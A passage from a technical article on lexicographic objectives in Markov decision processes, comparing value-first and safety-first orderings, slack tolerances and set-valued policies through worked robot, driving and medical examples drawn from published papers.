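The repair depends on stalling making the second objective worse. Minimizing risk favors stalling, because a robot that stays put can't fall. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conjecture that their technique extends to other second objectives, as long as the agent considers only policies that reach the target with probability 1 in the new model. But their second objective would still count only successful runs, while the value-first rule needs the risk over all runs. If failure ends a run before it reaches the target, every successful run is safe, so the risk given success is zero for all policies.

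### Requiring the agent to finish first

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) solves the problem for risk. It studies games in which an agent and an opponent take turns in a random environment; an MDP is such a game without the opponent. The agent has a ranked list of objectives, each to reach or avoid some set of states. The objectives can be ranked in any order, including safety first, but the paper's running example ranks reaching a target above avoiding unsafe states. This is the value-first order, with the probability of reaching the target as the value.

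In that example, the agent can choose between two gambles, each of which reaches the target with probability 1/2. The first always leads to an unsafe state, and the second avoids unsafe states with probability 1/4. The agent can also go back a step and return to the same choice. The right choice is the second gamble. But the first round of pruning keeps the option of going back, so an agent that then maximizes only safety goes back forever. It stays safe with probability 1 but reaches the target with probability 0.

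The missing condition is that the agent must have "tried everything" before it puts safety first. With one target, this means it has either reached the target or entered a state from which it can no longer reach it. Chatterjee and colleagues call these states the final set $F$. If target and unsafe states are absorbing, the method for this pair of objectives works as follows:

1. Find the highest probability of reaching the target from each state, and remove the actions that don't achieve it.
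2. For each state in $F$, compute the highest probability of staying safe from then on, and use it as the state's weight.
3. In the pruned model, maximise the expected weight of the first state in $F$ that the agent enters. A run that never enters $F$ scores 0.

They call the objective in the last step a quantified reachability objective, because the agent has to reach a set of states with different weights. For the delivery robot, $F$ contains "delivered intact" with weight 1 and "delivered damaged" with weight 0. Going scores 0.9, staying forever scores 0, and the detour scores 1, so the robot takes the detour if it has one and otherwise goes.

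The third step also requires reaching a target, $F$, so the same problem can arise there. When there is no detour, "stay" and "go" both have an action value of 0.9, and a program that picks any action with the best value can choose "stay" forever. It needs a policy that reaches $F$. In an MDP, the designer can build one by working backwards from $F$, repeatedly adding any state that has a best action with some chance of entering the set built so far, and fixing that action for the state. From every state the agent then has some chance of getting closer to $F$, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. In *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (2023), the longer version of their work, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for the whole list exactly when it takes only lexicographically optimal actions and is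 certain to reach $F$, whatever the opponent does.

They leave objectives based on total reward to future work. For a single agent whose rewards are never negative and whose optimal values are finite, the limit derived above gives the corresponding condition. The states with $V^*(s)=0$, where no reward is left to collect, take the place of $F$. If the agent has a positive probability of never reaching them, the expected uncollected reward can't shrink to zero, so a policy in the pruned MDP is value-optimal exactly when it reaches these states with probability 1. The designer weights each of these states by the highest probability of staying safe afterwards. If the robot can fail and still collect reward, a flag that records the failure sets the weight to 0.

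### Memory and computing time

When targets and unsafe states are not absorbing, the agent may need memory. Suppose a delivery robot passes the same crossing before and after it reaches the dock. Before the delivery, it has to drive towards the dock, even if that is risky. Afterwards, it has achieved its first objective, so it should take the safest road. The robot can't choose correctly between these from its current location alone. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the agent only has to remember which objectives it has already achieved or irrevocably failed. For $n$ objectives, this takes at most $n$ bits, and some problems need that many.

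The computing time depends mainly on the number of objectives and on whether there is an opponent. The standard problem is to decide whether the agent can guarantee a given list of probabilities. For a fixed number of objectives, this problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The same bound is the best known for games with a single objective, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the number of objectives can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely. The value-first rule avoids both difficulties because it has two objectives and no opponent. With absorbing states, the method solves three ordinary problems, each of which takes polynomial time in an MDP.

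Chatterjee and colleagues also timed their algorithm on several games. In one, which uses the value-first order, a robot tries first to reach a person in a burning building and second to avoid damage. With a 10 by 10 grid and 400,000 states, the algorithm took 548 seconds, compared with 435 seconds for solving the two objectives separately. Their solver is approximate, so the experiment tests speed rather than accuracy. Pruning by the first objective reduced the average number of actions per state from 2.52 to 1.01, which left almost no choices to make using the second objective. In a dice game where the player first maximises the chance of winning and then the chance of a draw, the average stayed at 1.48.

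## Why should value come before safety, or safety before value?

A designer can compute either order, so the choice depends on what the designer wants from the agent. One argument for putting value first is that choosing the safer of two equally good actions loses no value. Another is that some tasks are mandatory even if completing them means breaking a rule. Both arguments are sound in the cases they describe, but neither justifies putting value before safety in general.

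### Equal value, lower risk

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in both value and risk, and better in at least one. The forklift bay dominates the ledge because both take three steps and the bay is one-fifth as dangerous. A designer can discard the ledge without deciding how to weigh risk against value.

The bay is faster than the corridor but riskier, though, so dominance doesn't decide between them. The value-first rule chooses the bay only because it ranks time above danger from the start. The same argument supports a tie-break in the opposite order, since picking the policy with the most reward among equally safe ones doesn't reduce safety. Dominance is therefore a reason to have a tie-break under either order, but it doesn't show which criterion should come first.

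Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, tested the reverse order, minimizing risk first and expected cost second. They measure risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average total cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 2%. Several policies can share the lowest possible CVaR, because what the agent does in the good runs doesn't affect the CVaR. An earlier algorithm stays cautious even in runs that are going well. The new algorithm follows the cautious policy until the run can no longer affect the CVaR. It then switches to the policy with the lowest expected cost among those certain to keep the total cost at or below the point where the worst runs begin.

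They simulated 20,000 runs of each policy in four problems. With the cautious policies set to protect the worst 2% of runs, the average costs were:

| Problem | Runs | CVaR only | CVaR, then expected cost | Expected cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | worst 2% | 386.5 | 386.9 | 416.4 |
| | all | 286.2 | 250.4 | 235.6 |
| Betting game | worst 2% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| | all | 95.0 | 95.0 | 58.3 |
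| Treasure hunt by submarine | worst 2% | 502.3 | 503.0 | 575.0 |
| | all | 402.7 | 352.1 | 315.2 |
| Driving across Los Angeles (minutes) | worst 2% | 210.2 | 211.2 | 316.0 |
| | all | 167.4 | 164.1 | 120.2 |

In inventory control, where a cost of 400 means breaking even, the tie-break raises the average profit from about 114 to 150, and the worst runs still make about 13. It changes nothing in the betting game, because the only way to protect the worst 2% of runs is never to bet. In the driving problem, it saves three minutes on the average journey. Giving up caution would save 47 minutes on average but add more than an hour and a half to the worst journeys. Dominance justifies taking the three minutes. Giving up the other 44 for better worst cases is a trade-off, which Rigter and colleagues settle by putting risk first.

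### Tasks that must be done

An agent that puts safety strictly first may never start work. If every route to the dock carries some risk and staying at the charging station carries none, a delivery robot will stay at the charging station. A designer who needs the delivery made has to rank it above at least some of the safety rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that an autonomous system generally can't guarantee that it will satisfy every rule under all conditions.

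Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, study a car that has to reach a goal but can't do so without temporarily breaking a rule, such as staying in the right lane or keeping off the sidewalk. Their algorithm finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extend the idea to continuous motion. Their planner has three aims, in this order:

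1. Reach the goal.
2. Among the trajectories that reach it, minimise the "level of unsafety".
3. Among those, minimise a cost such as travel time.

The planner calculates a trip's level of unsafety for each rule by finding the shortest total time that would have to be deleted for the rest of the trip to obey the rule, then multiplying that time by the rule's weight. It adds up the results within each class of rules and compares trips by these totals lexicographically, starting with the highest class. If the sidewalk rule is in a higher class than the lane rule, a car that can pass a parked van by spending either a minute in the left lane or one second on the sidewalk uses the left lane.

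This argument supports putting the task before safety, but the reward in an MDP often measures more than whether the agent completes the task. Reyes Castro and colleagues put travel time last. In the warehouse, that ordering would send the robot through the corridor, because all three routes lead to the dock and only the corridor has no hazard. The value-first rule sends it through the bay because the reward in that example measures time. To follow the mandatory-task argument, the designer would have to reward only arrival and make speed a third criterion.

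Reyes Castro and colleagues don't put the task before every rule. Their car may leave the right lane when something blocks it, but they want it to avoid collisions at all times. Their model is also deterministic, so a trajectory either reaches the goal or doesn't. In a random environment, a strict task-first order would maximise the probability of reaching the goal, even if raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 meant breaking the rules far more often.

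Some tasks are mandatory because leaving them undone is dangerous. An aircraft about to run out of fuel may have to land even if doing so brings it too close to other aircraft. The designer can count running out of fuel as an unsafe outcome. A safety-first agent would then also land, as long as landing is less likely to end in disaster than staying in the air.

### When the reward leaves out the danger

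Suppose the warehouse has a fourth route, which takes only two steps but passes under a crane. The crane drops its load on the robot in 40 runs out of 100, just as the robot arrives. This route has a value of −1.9, compared with −2.71 for the bay. It is the only value-optimal route, so there is no tie to break. The value-first robot therefore accepts a failure probability of 0.4 to save one step. Even if the designer correctly listed the crane as a hazard, the list only affects the choice between routes that tie on value.

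If a mistake in the reward favours dangerous behaviour, every value-optimal action may be dangerous, and choosing the least dangerous of them may not help much. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an argument by Vamplew and co-authors that a single-number reward can encourage unsafe behaviour in safety-critical settings.

A safety-first agent likewise depends on the list of unsafe states. If the designer leaves the crane off the list, the route under it looks as safe as the corridor and is three steps shorter, so the safety-first robot takes it too. If the list is too broad, the robot may never leave the charging station. A designer who trusts the list more than the reward therefore has a reason to put safety first.

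A defender of the value-first rule can reply that the designer should have included the harm in the reward. Let each failure cost $h$ points, and ignore discounting. The expected losses are then:

| Route | Expected loss | With $h=100$ | With $h=200$ | With $h=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | $2+0.4h$ | 42 | 82 | 122 |
| Ledge | $3+0.05h$ | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Bay | $3+0.01h$ | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Corridor | $5$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |

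The robot goes under the crane only if $h$ is below about 2.6, takes the bay if $h$ is between 2.6 and 200, and takes the corridor if $h$ is above 200. This answers the objection, provided that the designer can find a reasonable penalty for a failure.

It also leaves much less for the tie-break to do. The ledge and the bay no longer tie, because the reward now accounts for the difference in danger. A tie between actions with different risks means that the benefit of the riskier one exactly pays for its extra danger, as with the bay and the corridor at $h=200$. If 200 is the right price, the designer has no reason to prefer either route. If the true harm is 300, breaking the tie in favour of the corridor saves one point, and if it is 100, this wastes one point. More generally, suppose two policies tie at the price $h$ and have risks $\rho_1>\rho_2$. If the true harm is $h_{\text{true}}$, choosing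 the safer policy gains

$$(\rho_1-\rho_2)(h_{\text{true}}-h).$$

The tie-break therefore helps on average only if the designer tends to set the penalty for unsafe actions too low. But a designer who suspects this should raise the penalty, which would also improve choices between actions that aren't tied.

The tie-break is also useful because discounting reduces how much a late failure lowers an action's value. The tie-break counts that failure in full, but only when choosing between actions whose values are still equal after the discounted harm is included.

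### A long walk to avoid a tiny risk

Putting safety first also has a drawback. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. She can walk up to 9,999 metres upstream and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross without risk. Each stroke takes her forward with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries her one place closer to the waterfall. The farther she walks before swimming, the lower her risk.

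Suppose three successful strokes are enough to cross. Her probability of drowning is about 4.5 in a million if she starts ten places above the waterfall, and about 1.6 in a trillion if she starts twenty places above it. Under a strict safety-first order, she must still take the bridge, because it has no risk.

Freire and Delgado prove that the strict order can add an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. The proof needs only one decision, between a high-cost route that always succeeds and a low-cost route that almost always does. They also simulated a smaller river, where the route over the bridge takes 201 steps, with currents that carry the swimmer off course with probability 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The strict order used the bridge for all three currents. Models that trade cost against success did not use the bridge at 0.4 and 0.6, and the swimmer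 still got across with a probability very close to 1.

The order they criticise maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises the expected cost of the runs that reach it. In the river problem, this puts safety first, because drowning is the only way to miss the goal. But it also puts value first if the designer defines value as the probability of reaching the goal. The problem therefore comes from ranking the objectives strictly. If the walker minimises distance first and risk second, she goes to the other extreme and swims from where she stands, even right above the waterfall.

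Freire and Delgado propose to score each run by

$$U=u(C)+K\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{goal reached}\},$$

where $C$ is the total cost of the run and $u$ falls as the cost rises but stays between two fixed limits. If $K$ is larger than the distance between the limits, every run that reaches the goal scores higher than every run that doesn't, whatever the costs. The agent then maximises the expected score, so a large saving can still justify a small drop in the probability of success.

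For example, suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Under the strict order, the agent chooses the first. Now let successful runs score $K+u(C)$ and failed runs score 0, with $K=2$ and $u(C)=e^{-0.1C}$, which lies between 0 and 1. The first policy scores about $0.90\times 2=1.80$ and the second about $0.89\times 2.90=2.59$, so the agent chooses the second. $K$ must exceed 89 to guarantee that the first policy scores higher regardless of the costs.

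So a designer can rank outcomes strictly, believing that no amount of saved walking makes up for an actual drowning, and still accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of one. The drawback of this score is that the agent has to track the cost so far, because the best action may depend on it. A simpler compromise is to keep the strict order but tolerate a small loss in the first criterion.

### What a strict order assumes about preferences

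Expected utility theory describes the preferences that lead to each kind of objective. It compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the decision-maker can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
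- **Continuity:** if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. Continuity is the axiom that lets the designer assign a finite penalty to harm. Suppose the designer prefers a three-step trip without an accident to a five-step trip without an accident, and prefers both to a collision. Continuity implies that at some probability of a collision, the designer is indifferent between risking the short trip and taking the long one. If a collision subtracts 200 points, that probability is 0.01.

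In 1954 Hausner dropped the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, preferences satisfy the other three axioms exactly when they can be represented by comparing lists of expected utilities lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation. Giving either value or safety strict priority is therefore consistent, although it rules out trading one against the other. Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utilities the lists contain or what they measure.

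To fill this gap, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First. Let $o^\dagger$ be the unsafe outcome. For any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\;\prec\;q.$$

Even the smallest chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, so the designer can trade safe outcomes against each other.

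The axiom only compares risky lotteries with safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one lottery has a 1% risk and another has a 2% risk. Both contain a 1% chance of $o^\dagger$, and by independence we can remove this shared part without changing the ranking. What remains of the first lottery is safe, and what remains of the second still has a risk of 1 in 99, so the first is better. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of safety, $p$ the lottery that applies if the agent stays safe, and $u'$ the utility of safe outcomes. The full lottery then has the two-part utility

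$$\big(\alpha-1,\;\alpha\,u'(p)\big).$$

The first part is minus the failure probability. The second part matters only if two lotteries are equally safe.

For decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that past events don't change preferences about the future. They prove that a policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it takes only actions whose list of optimal action values is lexicographically highest. It follows that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every state.

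The theorem doesn't cover an undiscounted failure probability, because its proof needs discount factors below 1. But the paper's own axioms require a safe step followed by certain failure to be exactly as bad as immediate failure, so the discount factor on safety must be 1. For finite MDPs the conclusion still holds, because pruning actions by failure probability is exact and the second stage then maximises ordinary discounted reward.

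Safety First supports putting safety before value. Swapping the two parts of its utility wouldn't produce the value-first rule, because the second part ignores any reward the agent collects in a run that ends in failure. Certain failure scores 0 on that part, while a safe trip of three steps scores −3, so the warehouse robot would crash on purpose if that part came first.

The value-first order instead compares the pair $(V,-\rho)$, where $V$ is the expected return over all runs, including the failed ones. This pair satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. To derive it, we would need an axiom that might be called Value First. Let $p$ have a higher expected return than $q$, and let $x$ and $y$ have equal expected returns. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$,

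$$\varepsilon\,p+(1-\varepsilon)\,x\;\succ\;\varepsilon\,q+(1-\varepsilon)\,y,$$

even if $x$ is certain to end in disaster and $y$ is perfectly safe. A second axiom would have to add that, if the expected returns are equal, the lottery with less risk is better.

Value First is hard to accept if the reward leaves out the harm. Under this rule, the robot chooses the ledge over the bay, at five times the risk, even if the ledge is worth only a thousandth of a point more.

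Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where the designer can't trade one aim against another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Value First is easier to defend if the return already gives the harm the right weight. The robot would then reject the ledge because of its expected loss, and the second criterion would decide only between options the designer considers equally good.

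## How often do optimal actions tie, and what does a tolerance add?

The value-first rule uses risk only to choose between actions that tie exactly for the highest value. Many decision problems have no such ties, and in those the rule makes the same choices as ordinary reward maximisation. A designer can let the rule compare the risk of more actions by tolerating a small loss of value, but small losses can add up over a long run.

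### Why exact ties are rare

Suppose every state-action pair has its own reward, which can be any real number. Take a state $s$ with at least two actions, choose one of them, $a$, and fix every reward except $r(s,a)$. Let $V_{-}$ be the optimal values when the agent may not take $a$ in $s$. If $a$ ties with another action for the highest value in $s$, the agent loses nothing by giving $a$ up, so $V^*=V_{-}$ and

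$$r(s,a)=V_{-}(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{-}(s').$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $r(s,a)$, so whatever the other rewards are, exactly one value of $r(s,a)$ produces a tie. With a slightly lower reward, $a$ is no longer optimal, and with a slightly higher one it is the only optimal action.

Each state-action pair adds one such condition, and each condition holds only on a surface in the space of all possible rewards. Finitely many surfaces have no volume, so the rewards that produce a tie form a set of measure zero. If a designer drew the rewards at random from a normal distribution, the probability of a tie in any state would be 0.

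### Where ties come from

Real rewards are rarely that arbitrary. The warehouse robot loses one point for every step, so a single number determines all its rewards. The ledge and the bay tie because both take three steps, and they would still tie if the robot lost 1.37 points per step.

Sparse goal rewards can also produce ties. If the agent earns 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and its moves always succeed, the discounted value of a route depends only on its length. An open 8 by 8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and they all tie. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) had to remove such ties for an experiment on Frozen Lake, where several routes take the same number of steps. On the 8 by 8 map, they added rewards between 0.001 and 0.004 to the actions.

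A tie helps the value-first rule only if the tied actions differ in risk. Such ties are less common, because if failure makes the agent lose its goal reward, a difference in risk also makes the actions differ in value. They arise mainly when the harm does not affect the reward, as in the warehouse, or when there is no reward left to collect. For example, after a robot has delivered its last parcel, every action may have a value of 0, so under the rule the robot can take the safest of all the ways home.

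### Allowing a small loss

To create more choice, the designer can keep every action whose value is within a slack $\eta\ge 0$ of the best:

$$A_\eta(s)=\{a\in A(s): Q^*(s,a)\ge V^*(s)-\eta\}.$$

The second stage then minimises the failure probability over $A_\eta(s)$ instead of $A^*(s)$. With a slack of 0, this is the strict rule.

In the example with states $s_0$ and $s_1$, a slack of 0.1 is enough to keep $c$ and $e$, which are each worth 9.9 instead of 10. The risk of $s_1$ drops from 0.30 to 0 because the agent can take $e$ there. The risk of $s_0$ drops from 0.10 to 0 because the agent can take either $c$, or $b$ followed by $e$. Both options return 9.9, so the agent gives up 0.1 of return to remove all the risk. Under the strict rule, it was a mistake to assume a safe continuation after $b$, but the assumption is now correct because the agent is allowed to take $e$.

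Slack also helps when the only optimal action is risky. The route under the crane has a value of −1.9 and a failure probability of 0.4, while the forklift bay has a value of −2.71. A slack of 0.81 lets the robot choose the bay, which lowers the failure probability to 0.01. The robot needs a slack of about 2.2 to choose the hazard-free corridor.

All policies of the strictly pruned MDP have the same value, but with slack their values can differ. If two equally safe actions are worth 9.95 and 9.9, the second stage may choose either. The designer should therefore add value again as a third criterion, to avoid losing value without gaining safety.

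The definition limits only the loss at a single step. The total loss of a policy is the discounted sum of its losses along the way, so for any policy that uses only actions in $A_\eta$,

$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\eta\;=\;\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss can be as large as 10, a hundred times the slack. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step at full speed and 0.9 at a safer, lower speed. Its value is 100 if it always runs at full speed, but a slack of 0.1 lets it run at the lower speed forever, for a value of 90. Tang and colleagues prove the same bound by expanding the value equation one step at a time.

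A loss of this size can mean that the agent never does its job. For the delivery robot at $\gamma=0.99$, going has value 1 and staying for one step has value 0.99. A slack of 0.01 therefore keeps "stay" as an option, and the second stage selects it at every step because it carries no risk. The robot never delivers and loses 1 point, which equals $0.01/(1-0.99)$.

### A rule that is no longer a ranking

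Safety has strict priority within the slack. With $\eta=0.1$, an agent gives up 0.1 points to reduce its risk from 0.0100 to 0.0099, as if a failure were as bad as losing at least 1,000 points. It would not give up 0.11 points to reduce its risk from 0.30 to 0, although this would be worthwhile if a failure were as bad as losing even half a point. Freire and Delgado object that strict orders can sacrifice a great deal for a negligible gain. Their objection still applies here, but the slack limits the sacrifice at each step.

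Slack also makes the choice between two actions depend on which other actions are available. Suppose an agent has a slack of 0.1 and only two actions, one worth 10 with a risk of 0.10 and one worth 9.9 with no risk. It takes the safe one. Now add a third action, worth 10.05 with a risk of 0.30. The threshold rises from 9.9 to 9.95, which excludes the safe action, so the agent takes the action worth 10, which has a risk of 0.10.

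No ranking of the actions can produce this pattern, because adding a lower-ranked action doesn't change which one ranks first. The axioms of the previous section can justify a strict lexicographic order, which is a ranking, but not the version with slack. The argument for slack is therefore practical, since it lets the agent choose a safer action while limiting how much value it gives up.

### Turning a total slack into a slack per state

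A designer is more likely to know how much value the agent may lose in total than how much it may lose at each step. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, start from the total. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, handles any number of ordered objectives. With two objectives, it works as follows:

1. Choose the total loss $\delta$ that the first objective may suffer from any state, and set $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$.
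2. Run ordinary value iteration on the first objective until the values have almost stopped changing.
3. In each state, keep the actions whose value for the first objective is within $\eta$ of the best.
4. Run value iteration on the second objective, using only the actions that remain.

The formula in the first step inverts the bound on the loss. If the agent loses at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ per step, it loses at most $\delta$ in total. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total slack of 10 gives 0.1 per state. For the delivery robot, a total slack of 0.1 gives 0.001 per state, which rules out staying.

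Wray and colleagues discount every objective, so a designer who wants the undiscounted failure probability has to replace the fourth step with the risk equation. *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends slack to agents that can't fully observe their state.

Wray and colleagues also let the order of the objectives vary between groups of states. The algorithm handles one group at a time, holding the values of the other groups fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. Their convergence proof needs an extra assumption, roughly that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

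They tested the method on a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The state includes the last two intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. An attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each transition. While the driver is attentive, the planner minimises travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds, and then fatigue, which here means time spent driving manually while tired. Once the driver is tired, the planner minimises fatigue first. On a map of central Boston, the resulting policy takes a direct route when the driver is attentive and a longer route, on roads where the car can drive itself, when the driver is tired.

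On road maps from ten cities, the algorithm took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum of the objectives. The New York map, with 3,608 states, took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics card. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi and a co-author (2025) tested orderings of the objectives that depend on the context, in simulation and on a mobile robot.

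### What a slack per state can't guarantee

The conversion keeps the total loss within $\delta$, but it may use only a small part of that slack. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 10 seconds, a car can lose at most a tenth of a second at each intersection. It therefore cannot take a single 5-second detour, even if it loses no other time on the trip. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax this worst-case limit in practice, but they then lose the guarantee.

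In the two-step example, limiting the loss at each step rules out a safer action that would have met the total limit. If the designer accepts a total loss of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 at each step keeps the total within this limit, because there are two steps and no discount. This slack excludes $c$ and $e$, which each lose 0.1 in a single step, and leaves the agent with $a$ at a risk of 0.10. Taking $c$ would have stayed within the total and removed the risk. Even if $a$ and $d$ each failed in 99 runs out of 100, the agent would still have to take one of them.

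Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein analysed this problem in 2015, in a paper on relaxed lexicographic preferences. They found that the policies produced by a slack per state can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack, according to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. For value and risk, the best policy is the one that solves

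$$\min_\pi\;\rho^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi(s_0)\ge V^*(s_0)-\delta.$$

Pineda and co-authors' method first computes $V^*(s_0)$ and then solves this constrained problem, which lets the agent use the whole allowance where it improves safety the most.

The best policy may now have to choose at random. With a total slack of 0.05, the safest deterministic policy within the limit takes $a$, at a risk of 0.10. An agent that tosses a coin between $a$ and $c$ has an expected return of 9.95 and a risk of 0.05. Miura and colleagues give a similar example and note that lexicographic value iteration can't find such policies because it searches only deterministic ones. A linear program can find the best randomized policy in polynomial time, whereas Pineda and co-authors showed that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard.

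A randomised policy can also reduce risk by sometimes abandoning the task. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a total slack of 0.1, the delivery robot's best policy is to stay put forever in one run out of ten and deliver at once in the others. Its value is then 0.9 and its risk 0.09. Miura and colleagues exclude this by studying stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal. They assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, and that any policy that may never reach it has an infinite expected first cost. Under these assumptions, they prove that some optimal policy is certain to reach the goal, whatever the slack.

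The total slack also applies only from $s_0$. Suppose a robot passes two crossings and loses 0.1 points for each danger it avoids. A total slack of 0.1 lets it avoid one. If the robot plans again at the second crossing with a fresh slack of 0.1, it may avoid both and lose 0.2. To keep to the limit, it has to follow its original plan or keep track of how much slack it has used.

The difference matters more in some problems than in others. In a racing problem tested by Miura and colleagues, a car minimises its time first, then its changes of velocity, and then its entries into unsafe locations. On two of three tracks, both methods achieved similar results on all three objectives, although the results of lexicographic value iteration fluctuated more as the slack changed. On the third, lexicographic value iteration failed to give up time for the other two objectives, but its results on them were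 not much worse. In a search-and-rescue problem, its results jumped as the slack increased, whereas the optimal policies moved gradually between speed and fuel use.

Miura and colleagues' search algorithm can solve for the total slack faster than a linear program. On one track with 74,636 states, the search took 23 seconds and generated only 3,766 states, while the linear program took 362 seconds. On another track, where the search had to cover more than half of the states, it was often no faster than the linear program.

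With more than two objectives, ranking them in a single chain can be too rigid. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) instead arranges the objectives in a graph without cycles, where each link has its own slack. A designer could let a delivery robot give up 0.5 points of its task score for safety but only 0.1 points to save energy, without ranking safety against energy.

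### Sets of actions for people to choose from

Other researchers keep near-optimal actions so that a person can make the final choice. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, propose policies that offer a set of actions in each state. A doctor might choose among them by side effects, cost or the patient's wishes, none of which the model includes. The guarantee has to hold whatever the person chooses, so Milani Fard and Pineau define the value of a set-valued policy $\Pi$ by the worst choice in every state:

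$$V^{\Pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\Pi}(s')\Big].$$

They require this to be at least $(1-\varepsilon)V^*(s)$ in every state. The same guarantee suits a second stage that minimises risk, because that stage also ignores value when it chooses among the actions offered to it.

They tested the idea on data from a trial with more than 4,000 patients with depression, who went through up to four steps of treatment. The model has 19 treatments and gives a reward of 1 for remission. For the second step of the trial, the policies offer the following numbers of treatments:

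| Depression score | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.015$ | $\varepsilon=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With no tolerance, each range of scores has only one optimal treatment, so a doctor who insisted on optimality would have no choice. The model's values are estimates, which almost never tie exactly even when two treatments are equally good. Accepting a 2% lower chance of remission gives the doctor between two and four options.

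Finding the largest sets is difficult because the options allowed in one state affect what the designer can allow in others. If the total allowance is enough to avoid only one of two crossings, the designer can offer the detour at either one but not both. Milani Fard and Pineau show two sets of options that each meet the limit but exceed it when combined. Their search takes exponential time in the worst case, but it took only two minutes for the depression model at $\varepsilon=0.02$.

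They also propose a faster, conservative rule, which assumes that the agent will lose the full fraction $\varepsilon$ of the value from the next step onwards. Rearranging their condition shows that it keeps an action only if

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,r(s,a).$$

An action that earns nothing immediately must therefore be exactly optimal to qualify, so the tolerance has almost no effect when the goal reward is sparse. This probably explains why Tang and colleagues found no near-equivalent actions with the conservative rule on the larger Frozen Lake map, where most steps earn 0.004 or less. With a fixed total slack $\delta$ instead of a fraction, the same reasoning gives Wray and colleagues' limit of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ per state.

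Tang and colleagues use a less cautious rule for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They too measure the tolerance as a fraction of the value, because the same fixed loss could matter far more to a very sick patient than to a healthier one. Their rule keeps an action if its worst-case value, given the sets of actions offered later, is at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s)$. When no state can recur, exactly one choice of sets satisfies this rule. When states can recur, there may be no such choice. In one of their examples, the rule accepts stepping back from the goal as long as the agent later goes forward. But once the set includes stepping back, the worst case is an agent that goes back and forth forever, so the rule excludes it.

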